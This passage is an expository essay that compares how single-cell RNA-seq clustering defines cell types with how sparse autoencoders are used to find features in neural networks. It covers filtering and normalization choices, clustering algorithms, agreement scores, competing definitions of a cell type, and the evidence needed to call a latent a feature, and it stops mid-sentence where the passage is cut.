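# How cell types found by clustering depend on method, and what this teaches about discovering features in neural networks

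## How cell clusters and network features are computed

Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, without predefined labels. Biologists use it to find out what types of cell a tissue contains. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, and a program groups cells with similar measurements into clusters. The biologists then decide which clusters represent cell types, meaning kinds of cell that exist in the organism regardless of how the data are analyzed. The clusters depend on many settings in the program, and biologists have debated for about a decade how much to trust them.

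People who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A trained network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside such networks) want to know which properties of the input, called features, those numbers represent. Training doesn't produce a list of features, so researchers look for them with a second network, the sparse autoencoder, and treat its units, called latents, as evidence for features. Changing the size of the autoencoder, or only the random numbers it starts from, produces a different set of latents. Cell clustering and training a sparse autoencoder both follow a fixed order of steps, and most of the steps require a person to choose a number.

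### From tissue to named clusters

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into molecules of messenger RNA (mRNA). Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these molecules in each cell. In the common droplet version, a machine captures each cell in its own droplet, with chemicals that break the cell open and tag its mRNA. One tag, the barcode, identifies the droplet. Another, the unique molecular identifier, identifies the individual molecule, so that software can later distinguish separate original molecules from laboratory copies of the same one. According to *Practical bioinformatics pipelines for single-cell RNA-seq data analysis* (He, Lin and Chen, 2022), a run covers up to about 10,000 cells but typically detects only 1,000 to 3,000 genes per cell, a small part of those the cell uses. The result is a count matrix with a row for each barcode and a column for each gene, where each entry is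 the number of molecules found. The matrix often has more than 20,000 columns, and most entries are zero.

Some barcodes come from droplets that held no cell, two cells, or a dying cell whose mRNA had leaked out, leaving mainly the mRNA inside its mitochondria. To remove these, analysts set cut-offs on the number of molecules per barcode, the number of genes detected, and the share of molecules that come from mitochondrial genes. He et al. discard barcodes with fewer than 1,000 molecules, fewer than 500 genes or more than 20% mitochondrial counts. *The Poisson distribution model fits UMI-based single-cell RNA-sequencing data* describes a standard workflow in Seurat, a widely used software package, that keeps cells with 200 to 2,500 genes and at most 5% mitochondrial counts. A cell with 3,000 genes and 10% mitochondrial counts would pass the first filter but exceed both upper limits of the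 second.

Arbatsky, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seurat function argument values in scRNA-seq data analysis* that there is no agreed rule for these cut-offs. In their worked example, filtering reduces 5,380 cells to 3,002, and they leave open whether a loss of 44% is high or low. A strict filter can also remove healthy cells, such as those of heart muscle, which have a lot of mitochondrial activity. In *Current best practices in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, a tutorial that many laboratories follow, Luecken and Theis (2019) therefore advise starting with loose cut-offs and returning to this step if the clusters later make no sense.

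The next step is normalization. Two identical cells can yield different total counts because the chemistry captures a different share of the molecules each time. Analysts usually correct for this by dividing each count by the cell's total, multiplying by a fixed number (10,000 by default in Seurat), and taking the logarithm of the result plus one. Four molecules of a gene in a cell with 2,000 molecules and eight in a cell with 4,000 both become 20 per 10,000 before the logarithm. This is correct if the only difference is that a larger share of the second cell's molecules was captured. If the second cell held twice as much mRNA, normalization removes a real difference, and the analyst can't tell from the counts alone which is the case. Other methods make other assumptions, so the normalization method is also the analyst's choice.

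Most genes are of little use for telling cells apart, so the analyst keeps those whose activity varies most from cell to cell, given their average level. The analyst also chooses how many to keep. Seurat's default is 2,000, and Luecken and Theis recommend between 1,000 and 5,000. Many analysts then rescale every gene to the same mean and variance so that all genes count equally. Luecken and Theis found no consensus on this step and skip it themselves.

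Two thousand genes still make a space of two thousand dimensions, much of it noise. Principal component analysis replaces the genes with new axes, each a weighted mix of genes. The first axis runs along the direction in which the cells differ most, the second along the direction of most remaining difference, and so on down. The analyst keeps the first few and drops the rest, often by looking for a bend in a plot of how much variation each axis accounts for. In Luecken and Theis's example, with cells from mouse gut, the bend comes between the fifth and the seventh. (The coloured scatter plots in papers on single cells usually come from a separate flattening to two dimensions, t-SNE or UMAP, which serves for looking at the data.)

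From here on, "similar" means close together along the remaining axes. Software links each cell to its *K* nearest neighbours, with *K* commonly between 5 and 100. *Clustering*, a chapter in the handbook of Bioconductor, a large open-source project for genomics software, describes a version that then builds a second graph, which links two cells if they have neighbours in common, with a stronger link the more neighbours they share.

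Clusters are the densely linked parts of this graph. The Louvain algorithm scores each division of the graph by its modularity, which compares the number of links inside clusters with the number expected if links were placed at random. It starts with every cell in its own cluster and moves cells, one at a time, into whichever neighbouring cluster raises the modularity most. It then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process until no move raises the modularity. The Leiden algorithm, a later revision, adds a step that prevents a cluster from consisting of disconnected pieces. Both usually have a resolution setting, which changes how the algorithm weighs actual against expected links. A higher value gives more and smaller clusters.

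Published analyses choose quite different values for these settings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Gene-Network Analysis Prioritise a TREM2/LGALS3/GPNMB Scar-Associated Macrophage Programme* used 1,500 genes, 30 components and 15 neighbours for immune cells from cirrhotic livers, and chose a resolution of 0.90 after trying values from 0.6 to 1.3. *Single-Cell Dissection of Inflammatory Suppression and Stemness Plasticity* used 2,000 genes, 15 components and a resolution of 0.7 for lung cancer cells. *Accurate quantification of nascent and mature RNAs from single-cell and single-nucleus RNA-seq* reports 50 components. The settings perhaps should differ because the tissues do, but nobody has a formula for choosing them based on the tissue.

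The clustering algorithm gives each cell a cluster number. To find out what kind of cell a cluster contains, researchers use a statistical test to compare each gene's activity inside the cluster with its activity in all the other cells. The top-ranked genes become the cluster's marker genes. The p-values are too small because the same data were used to define the clusters, a problem statisticians call double dipping, but Luecken and Theis argue that the ranking is still usable. The marker genes also depend on the other cells in the dataset, so the same cells get different markers when they are compared with different cells.

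In the last step, annotation, the analyst names each cluster by comparing its marker genes with the literature or a reference atlas. In mouse gut, high activity of the gene *Tff3* points to goblet cells, and *Defa24* to Paneth cells. Programs can now copy names from an atlas automatically, and Luecken and Theis recommend combining them with a check by hand where a suitable atlas exists. The analyst also has to decide how specific the names should be. Some biologists are content with "T cells", while others want to distinguish CD4 from CD8 T cells, which requires clustering fine enough to separate them. A cluster can also reflect a temporary cell state, such as stress or division.

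### From activations to labelled latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the list that passes from layer to layer has 768 entries. Each list is like one row of the count matrix, with a token in place of a cell.

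The obvious approach is to check which inputs make each neuron respond. This occasionally works. Some neurons in image networks seem to respond only to curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the more usual case, in which a single neuron responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

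Elhage and colleagues explain it by superposition. A network can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature has a direction in the space of activations, instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap a little. They showed this in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in the features near it, but this is less of a problem when features are rarely active, because two are seldom active at once. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.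 Researchers who use sparse autoencoders are in effect assuming that enough of it does.

If the bet is right, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very long list, and the task is to recover the list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version like this:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

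$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It takes the activation vector $x$, subtracts an offset, multiplies by a matrix, adds a second offset, and replaces every negative result with zero, which is all that ReLU does. The outcome $z$ has one number for each latent, and there are usually many more latents than entries in $x$. The second line is the decoder. Every latent owns one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and that column is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, adds them up with the offset, and so arrives at $\hat{x}$, an attempt to rebuild $x$. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets, over a great many tokens, to make the following loss small:

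$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' values (the L1 norm) multiplied by $\lambda$, which the analyst chooses. With a larger $\lambda$, fewer latents are active and the reconstruction gets worse.

The aim is to limit the number of active latents, L0. But a count changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training, which is why the penalty uses the sum of the latents' values instead. Training could lower this penalty without changing $\hat{x}$ by shrinking every latent and lengthening every decoder column to compensate. The standard fix, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes, is to hold the length of each decoder column at one. Even then, the penalty pushes the active latents below the values that would give the best reconstruction.

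Gao and colleagues remove the penalty. In their TopK version, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, for example, the values 0.1, 4.0, 0.3 and 2.5 become 0, 4.0, 0 and 2.5. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, and the analyst sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for a $\lambda$ that produces it. At equal sparsity, their TopK autoencoders also reconstructed better than the ReLU ones. Other variants include JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold.

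The analyst's decisions thus include the layer, the text to run through the model, the variant, the sparsity, the dictionary size (the number of latents) and the random seed. Dictionary sizes vary widely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, mostly train 16,384 latents on GPT-2, with 64 active per token, while Gao and colleagues trained 16 million on GPT-4. Latents can stop activating during training and never recover, leaving part of the dictionary unused. Gao and colleagues lost up to 90% of their latents this way without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest autoencoder with them.

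A trained autoencoder gives each latent a direction but no name. To label a latent, researchers run text through the model and collect the passages that activate the latent most. There are too many latents to label by hand, so a language model reads the passages and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. Researchers then score the explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) applied a detection test to every latent of two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each. In this test, a model uses the explanation to judge which of 200 passages activate the latent, half of which do. Scores run from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.72. One latent, explained as marking percent symbols after numbers, scored 0.95.

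Explaining a feature from its top passages is like annotating a cell cluster from its marker genes, but an explanation can be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues describe an example from earlier work, a unit that responded at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because it covered every case in which the unit responded, and the scoring method gave little weight to the other uses of "stop", where the unit did not respond. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to become more common as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific.

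### Comparing one result with another

Both procedures always return categories, whether or not those categories are real. Luecken and Theis note that any clustering algorithm will divide whatever data it gets, and an autoencoder with 16,384 latents produces 16,384 directions whether or not the network uses any of them. One can check a program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs against the photographs' labels, but nobody has the true list of cell types in a blood sample, let alone of features in GPT-2. Modularity and reconstruction error measure how well the categories fit the graph or the activations, but not whether they are real. The results also vary with the method and settings. The Bioconductor handbook applies graph clustering to the same 4,147 blood cells several times and gets 11 clusters by default, 10 with a larger number of neighbours, 12 with another way of weighting the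 links, 6 at a low resolution, and 60 with the Leiden algorithm and a different measure of quality. It advises analysts not to worry about the best clustering, but to name the clusters and change the settings if they are not the ones of interest. That is reasonable for exploring, but it lets analysts select the result that fits their expectations.

When the correct cell types are unknown, we can still measure how far two clusterings of the same cells agree. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on the plain Rand index, the fraction of cell pairs on which the two clusterings agree. They agree on a pair if both put the two cells together or both keep them apart. For example, one run might group six cells as {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and another as {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Six cells make 15 pairs. Both runs put A with B, and both put D, E and F together, which makes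 4 pairs. Both keep A and B apart from D, E and F, which makes 6 more. The runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so the plain Rand index is 0.67.

Some of that agreement is luck. The first run joins 6 of the 15 pairs and the second joins 7. If one shuffled the cells at random and kept the cluster sizes, both runs would join the same pair 15 × 6/15 × 7/15 = 2.8 times on average, and both would separate the same pair 15 × 9/15 × 8/15 = 4.8 times, for 7.6 agreements in all. The ARI asks how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the two runs have covered:

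$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{10 - 7.6}{15 - 7.6} \approx 0.32$$

Suppose the second run had returned {A, B}, {C, D} and {E, F}. The plain index would again be 10 out of 15, but 8.4 agreements would now be expected by chance, so the ARI would fall to 0.24. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Values in between are harder to interpret. Bioconductor's *Clustering, redux* warns that the size of an ARI means little by itself and is most useful for comparing which clusterings are more alike, though it gives 0.5 as a rough threshold for good agreement. In its blood data, reducing the number of neighbours from 10 to 5 gives an ARI of 0.82. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Rich, Moses and colleagues, 2024) reports an ARI of 0.53 between clusterings of one blood dataset from Seurat and its main alternative, Scanpy, each run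 with default settings.

The ARI does not suit latents, because a cell belongs to one cluster while a token activates many latents at once. Researchers instead match latents one by one. Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in the next, and researchers usually compare decoder columns. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For columns of length one, it equals the dot product. The vector (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 with (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with (0.6, 0.8). Gerasimov and colleagues follow earlier work in counting 0.7 or more as a match, which would accept the first pair and reject the second. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which would be loose in two dimensions but is much stricter in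 768, where two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

A simple way to match latents is to pair each one with its nearest counterpart in the other run, even if several latents end up with the same counterpart. Paulo and Belrose prefer a strict one-to-one pairing, and use the standard Hungarian algorithm to find the one with the highest average similarity. They do this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's, and call a latent shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The choice of rule seems to make little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

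## Cluster, cell type and feature: what is being claimed

Anyone with the same data, code and random seed can check that an analysis put 212 cells in cluster 7. But a claim about a cell type is about the organism, so it can be wrong even if the computation ran correctly.

A temporary cell state can also produce a cluster. Dividing cells switch on the same genes whatever their type, and *A who's who of cell types in skeletal muscle* warns that this can make them appear to lie between types. Sequencing also measures each cell at only a single moment. Defining types from these measurements assumes that a cell's gene activity stays fairly constant, as the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter points out.

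Whether a cell can change back does not reliably separate type from state. Division is a temporary state, and a T cell that divides is still a T cell afterwards. But club cells, which biologists count as a type, can also change back. *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates* describes them turning back into basal cells in mice after an injury. Domcke and Shendure (2023), in *A reference cell tree will serve science better*, instead call a difference a state only if it leaves the cell's developmental potential (what its descendants can become) unchanged. This rule is clear, but nobody can read developmental potential directly off a table of RNA counts.

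### Four accounts of a cell type

Biologists have no agreed definition of a cell type, and the names in use come from several periods and methods. Domcke and Shendure note that in the retina, horizontal cells are named for their shape and position, photoreceptors for their function, and Müller glia for a scientist. According to *Representing and extracting knowledge from single-cell data*, definitions have largely followed the available instruments, from microscopes to machines that sort cells by their surface proteins.

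Arendt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a cell type is a unit of evolution, a set of cells that change together over evolutionary time, partly independently of the organism's other cells. They argue that one type can change without the rest, even though all the cells carry the same genome, because each type has its own core regulatory complex. This is a set of molecules, chiefly transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off), that maintains the type's identity. *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations* summarizes the view as saying that a new type has a new complex with at least one new transcription factor. On this view, cells can look alike and still belong to different types. Striated muscle cells in jellyfish and their relatives resemble those of humans, but *New hypotheses of cell type diversity and novelty* reports that the two arose independently.

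Domcke and Shendure object that it is hard to match cell types across distantly related species, and that most biomedical research concerns humans and a few other animals anyway. The definition also focuses on mature cells rather than how they developed. The most important objection for clustering is that nobody has a rule for deciding which molecules belong to a complex, or how different two complexes must be to count as two types.

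In a 2022 review, the neuroscientist Zeng also starts from evolution but treats cell types as categories that biologists have to work out from several kinds of data, such as RNA, the shape of the cell and its connections. Clusters based on RNA are then "putative types". Zeng considers RNA a good proxy because many of these clusters match types already known from other methods, and some recur across species. Zeng leaves open whether the clusters are true types and how finely to divide them. But the kinds of data don't always agree, as Zeng acknowledges, and then someone has to decide which of them counts for more.

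Domcke and Shendure want to define a cell type by its place in a tree of development. Their model is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 1,000 cells as an adult and develops through the same cell divisions every time. One of its neurons is named MS paapaaa. MS is the founder cell it descends from, and each letter after that records whether the front (anterior) or rear (posterior) daughter came next in its ancestry. New data would add detail to such a tree without redrawing the categories. But ancestry alone can separate cells that are otherwise alike. The worm's IL1 and IL2 neurons have different founder cells but almost indistinguishable RNA, and sea urchin neurons come from two layers of the embryo. They therefore propose a "consensus ontogeny", a tree merged from many individuals that records both ancestry and molecular state. They describe how one might build it for larger animals,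 but it doesn't exist yet.

On the last account, a cell type is a valley, or basin, in a continuous landscape, and a cell returns to it after a small disturbance. The image comes from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside into one of several valleys. Valleys can be shallow or run into each other, so this account allows for intermediate cells. *Cell types as species* mentions a related proposal to treat types as fuzzy sets, where each cell has a probability of belonging to each of several types. RNA counts show where cells are in the landscape but not which way they are moving, so a dense group of cells may be at the bottom of a valley or may be passing slowly through that region.

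### Inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus

Area CA1 of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is a good place to test these accounts because biologists had studied its inhibitory neurons for decades before single-cell sequencing and had proposed at least 23 classes. Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018), in *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, sequenced 3,663 of these cells from mice and obtained 49 clusters in 10 large groups, which they call continents. They matched 41 clusters to known types and suggested that the other eight were new.

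Harris and colleagues tested whether neighbouring clusters were separate by calculating, for each pair, how much better each cell's gene activity fitted one cluster than the other. A histogram of these differences should have two peaks if the clusters are separate and one if they form a continuum. They summarized the result as d′, the distance between the two groups relative to their spread. Basket cells and axo-axonic cells had a d′ of 7.2 and two clear peaks. Ivy cells and one kind of neurogliaform cell had a d′ of 1.5 and a single peak, so the algorithm had split a continuum in two. A third pair fell in between, at 3.1. They remark that whether two classes are discrete or continuous is itself a matter of degree.

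They also described each cell by a single continuous score, calculated without the clusters and chosen to predict the activity of as many genes as possible. The score varied within clusters as well as between them. It was highest in fast-firing neurons that contact the cell bodies of their targets, and lower in those that contact distant branches or other inhibitory neurons. The score may partly reflect a cell's state. In one class of neuron from the visual cortex, the genes associated with a high score also tended to respond when mice saw light after a period in darkness (a correlation of 0.26). The correlation was 0.11 in a second class and not significant in a third.

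The number of clusters depended on how much data Harris and colleagues had. When they reran the analysis on random subsets, the number of clusters rose roughly linearly with the number of cells, and also rose with the number of molecules per cell, and showed no sign of levelling off. They concluded that the question of how many classes a circuit contains has no clearly defined answer.

But the clusters also corrected the older list. Three of the 23 classes fell into one cluster. Earlier researchers had stained each of the three for a different few proteins, so they could not have noticed that the classes matched. Harris and colleagues then stained new tissue. Among cells that stained intensely for the protein NOS1, all 20 tested for SST and NPY had both, and 35 of the 42 tested for PENK had it, as one would expect if the three classes were the same.

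Basket and axo-axonic cells can count as two types under all four accounts. Their RNA differs sharply, and their axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals) end on different parts of the target cell. Electrical recordings alone might not have revealed the difference, since *Transcriptional and morphological profiling of parvalbumin interneuron subpopulations in the mouse hippocampus* describes these cells as apparently uniform in their biophysics.

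Ivy and neurogliaform cells are harder to classify. Their axons reach different parts of the target cell, but their RNA shows no gap, and Zeng's account gives no rule for choosing between the two kinds of evidence. Ancestry helps with the neurogliaform cells, which come from two regions of the embryo and fall into two continents. But ivy cells appear to come from the same region as the neurogliaform cells they blend into, so ancestry at that level doesn't separate them. The evolutionary account would need a difference in their regulatory complexes to count them as two types, but it has no rule for how large the difference must be. The landscape account describes the gradient well but gives no reason to count two types rather than one. Here it seems more useful to check each boundary for a gap than to choose one account for the whole region.

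### From a cluster to a cell type

"The algorithm returned this cluster" and "this cell type exists" are a long way apart. To get from one to the other, a biologist has to assume five things:

1. The groups are in the data. This fails when an algorithm divides a uniform population because of noise, or lays several clusters along a gradient.
2. The pattern comes from the living cells. This fails if the cluster consists of droplets that held two cells, of cells damaged during preparation, or of cells that differ only because a laboratory processed them on another day.
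3. The difference lasts. This fails if the cells are dividing, stressed or recently active.
4. The difference is of the kind that makes a type. The answer depends on the account. Sea urchin neurons from the two embryonic layers pass if ancestry decides and fail if regulation does.
5. The edge of the cluster is the edge of the type. This fails when a type is too rare to get a cluster of its own. Harris and colleagues saw a few cells with features of both basket and axo-axonic cells, but too few for their algorithm to separate.

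Measuring more cells reduces the effect of noise and makes rare types easier to find. It provides much less evidence that a difference between cells lasts, and none that the difference is the right kind to separate cell types. A cluster that isn't evidence for a new type can still be useful, for example as a sign that some of the cells were under stress.

### Can a better algorithm settle it?

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take the distances between points and return one grouping. He stated three conditions that a good method might meet:

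- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the grouping, so it makes no difference whether one measures in metres or feet.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

No method can meet all three. Suppose a method puts four points, A, B, C and D, in one group when all distances are 1, but returns the pairs {A, B} and {C, D} when distances are 1 within the pairs and 10 between them. If we start with all distances at 1 and shrink those within the pairs to 0.1, the method must still return one group by consistency, because all four points were already in the same group. If we then multiply every distance by 10, the method must still return one group by scale invariance. But the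 distances are now 1 within the pairs and 10 between them, for which the method returns two pairs. The general proof shows that the same conflict arises whenever a method can return both a grouping and a finer version of it, and richness requires that it can.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, which keeps joining the closest points until a stopping rule applies. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates only richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency.

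The theorem rules out a method that satisfies all three conditions on every possible dataset. It doesn't show that cell types are unreal, or that all groupings of a particular dataset are equally good. One can also reject a condition, and consistency is the obvious candidate. Moving points closer together within a cluster can create tight subgroups, which a sensible method might then report separately. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that the impossibility comes largely from Kleinberg's formalism. Their formalism scores groupings instead of returning one, and requires only that such a movement not lower the original grouping's score. Other groupings' scores may then rise even more, and all three conditions become compatible.

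A method can also return nested clusters, with small groups inside larger ones. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that infinitely many such methods meet versions of the three conditions adapted to hierarchies. The methods differ in the details, and none makes all the divisions that the others make, but all recover clusters that are far enough apart. This resembles CA1, where the continents are clear and the divisions inside them are not. However, the theorem concerns ideal methods, not the software that biologists use.

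Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that even complete knowledge of the data wouldn't determine the clusters. His example is a distribution made by adding five bell-shaped components. It has four peaks and, with a suitable cut-off, three separate regions of high density. The best division into five compact groups cuts across the components. Each of these groupings is right for some purpose. For example, someone who wants to represent every point by a nearby typical one needs compact groups, even where no gap separates them.

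Hennig distinguishes realist aims, where researchers want to discover a structure that exists independently of their analysis, from constructive aims, where they want a convenient division. Someone building an atlas of cell types has a realist aim. Someone who divides blood cells into groups to make a report easier to read has a constructive aim, and needn't worry whether the groups are natural. Even with a realist aim, researchers have to say what counts as a real difference, because the same objects often fall into several real groupings.

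Some clusterings are still better than others. Hennig wants researchers to state what they require of a cluster and choose the method accordingly. They should select variables based on the research question rather than on the clusters they hope to find. He thinks it is often reasonable to change the requirements after seeing the results, but researchers then normally need new data to confirm what they found.

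### From a latent to a feature

We can be as certain that an autoencoder has a given latent as that an algorithm returned cluster 7, but a feature is supposed to belong to the network under study. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that can't be divided further. Leask and colleagues found evidence against this in their experiments.

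"This latent is a feature for percent symbols" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the latent describes the data, meaning that it is active on percent symbols and little else. We can check this by running text through the model. The explanation scores from the previous section are evidence of this kind, so they test the label more than the network.

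A stronger claim is that the network represents the property. In a loose sense this is nearly always true, because the activations come from the text and retain a lot of information about it. The claim is more interesting if it means that the network has a separate direction for the property. A latent can describe the data perfectly even if the network has no such direction. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents six features, three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn one latent for each feature and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. Since training favours fewer active latents, the larger autoencoder may well learn the combinations. Its "blue square" latent then responds to all blue squares and nothing else, even though the network represents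 "blue" and "square" only as separate features.

The strongest claim is that the network uses the property to produce its output. A layer may carry information that no later layer uses, such as whether a word is capitalized. To test whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. If removing the direction of a latent labeled "stop" changes the output, the direction matters, but the label could still be wrong, because the latent may respond only to "don't stop" and "can't stop".

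Inferring a feature from a latent can thus fail in much the same ways as inferring a cell type from a cluster. The latent may be a product of the training objective, its label may be too broad, or it may reflect a difference that the network does not use. Which failures matter depends on the aim, as Hennig argued about clusters. Latents that describe the text are enough for searching a collection of documents, but explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires knowing what the model used.

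### Where the comparison breaks down

Biologists usually cluster cells so that each one belongs to exactly one group. In an autoencoder, dozens of latents can be active on a single token, and their contributions add up to the reconstruction. Kleinberg's theorem is about groupings, so it does not directly apply to autoencoders. A closer biological counterpart to a latent may be the continuous score of Harris and colleagues, which describes a cell alongside its type. A cell can be a basket cell and also have a high score, just as a token can activate both the "blue" and "square" latents.

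Cells are also physical objects. A biologist who doubts a cluster can return to the tissue, stain it for a protein and look for the cells, as Harris and colleagues did. The network's activations are just as real, but they don't come divided into units that can be counted, so researchers also have to ask whether a direction in them is a unit at all.

Ancestry may be the most important difference between cell types and features. Cells descend from other cells, and cell types have an evolutionary history, so two of the four accounts can draw on more than present similarity. Features have no obvious equivalent. A network has a training history, and researchers can save copies of the network during training, but a feature doesn't descend from an earlier one by anything like cell division.

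However, networks are much easier to experiment on than cells. Sequencing normally destroys the cell, so biologists get only one measurement of it and cannot see what it would have done next. Researchers can run the same network on the same text as often as they like, record every activation, change one and compare the outputs.

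## Normalization and choice of algorithm: how similarity is defined

A clustering algorithm groups cells that are close together, and the distance between two cells depends on how the analyst has processed the counts. Two analysts can therefore disagree about which cells are alike before either chooses an algorithm.

### What one extra molecule is worth

As a formula, the usual log normalization, with a scale factor such as Seurat's 10,000, is:

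$$\log\left(\text{scale} \times \frac{\text{count}}{\text{cell total}} + 1\right)$$

The scale factor looks like a choice of units, but because of the added one it isn't. In a cell with 1,000 molecules, the lowest counts come out like this:

| Scale factor | Count of 0 | Count of 1 | Count of 2 | Step from 0 to 1, relative to step from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.7 times |
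| 10,000 | 0 | 2.40 | 3.04 | 3.7 times |
| 100,000 | 0 | 4.62 | 5.30 | 6.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 6.91 | 7.60 | 10 times |

A larger scale factor gives more weight to whether a gene shows up at all, and less to how active it is.

The choice of scale can change which cells are neighbours. Suppose cells P, Q and R have 1,000 molecules each, and we compare them on two genes. P has 0 molecules of one gene and 2 of the other, Q has 1 and 2, and R has 0 and 40. At a scale of 10,000, P is 2.4 away from Q and 2.9 from R, so Q is nearer. At 1,000,000, the distances are 6.9 and 3.0, so R is nearer. The single molecule that separates P from Q could easily be due to chance, since sequencing captures only a small part of a cell's mRNA.

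*Comparison of transformations for single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber, 2023) explains why the largest of these scale factors is hard to justify. The logarithm is meant to even out the noise. Counts vary more for very active genes than for less active ones, so a difference between 0 and 100 molecules means more than one between 1,000 and 1,100. How much to compress the high counts depends on how noisy they are. For a gene with an average count of $\mu$, the standard model gives a variance of $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$, where the overdispersion $\alpha$ measures variation beyond that of random sampling.

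Within one cell, multiplying by the scale factor and adding one is the same, up to a constant factor, as adding $y_0$ to the raw count, where $y_0$ is the cell's total count divided by the scale factor. This suits data with an overdispersion of about $1/(4y_0)$. For a cell with 5,000 molecules, Seurat's default scale factor of 10,000 gives a $y_0$ of 0.5 and an overdispersion of 0.5, which is fairly close to real data. A scale factor of 1,000,000 gives a $y_0$ of 0.005 and an overdispersion of 50, about a hundred times that of typical datasets. For a gene that averages 10 molecules, overdispersions of 0.5 and 50 imply variances of 60 and 5,010.

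*Use of "default" parameter settings when analyzing single cell RNA sequencing data* (Schneider et al., 2020) measured the effect of the scale factor on clustering 4,344 cells from one ovarian tumour. The baseline analysis, with a scale of 10,000, gave 14 clusters. At 100,000, one cluster merged with the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. At 1,000, a new cluster appeared, made up of cells that had been classified as macrophages and were now classified as B cells. These are quite different immune cells, so the change matters to someone studying the tumour's immune response. Most other cells stayed in the same clusters, with an ARI of around 0.8 against the baseline.

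Replacing the log normalization altogether had a larger effect. The two other methods that Seurat offers gave 10 and 11 clusters, with ARIs of around 0.6. The broad names mostly stayed the same, but the fibroblasts (cells of connective tissue) formed three clusters with log normalization and two with each of the other methods, which divided them differently. Schneider and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied how Seurat selects variable genes. Of the 1,750 genes that at least one of its three methods selected, only 439 were selected by all three, yet just 2% of cells got a different name. In this tumour, at least, the broad types depended much less on these choices than the divisions within them did.

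### Comparing transformations

Other transformations value the first molecule differently. Pearson residuals subtract the count $\mu$ that one would expect for the gene in a cell of that size, and divide by the expected spread:

$$r = \frac{\text{count} - \mu}{\sqrt{\mu + \alpha\mu^2}}$$

This transformation is linear for any one gene in a given cell, so the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. But the steps are much larger for rare genes. With an overdispersion of 0.05, one more molecule raises the transformed value by about 3.2 for a gene with an expected count of 0.1, but by only 0.26 for a gene with an expected count of 10. Other methods fit a statistical model of each cell's underlying gene activity and use the model's estimates in place of the counts.

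Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber compared 22 transformations by the nearest neighbours that each cell ends up with. They ran three tests:

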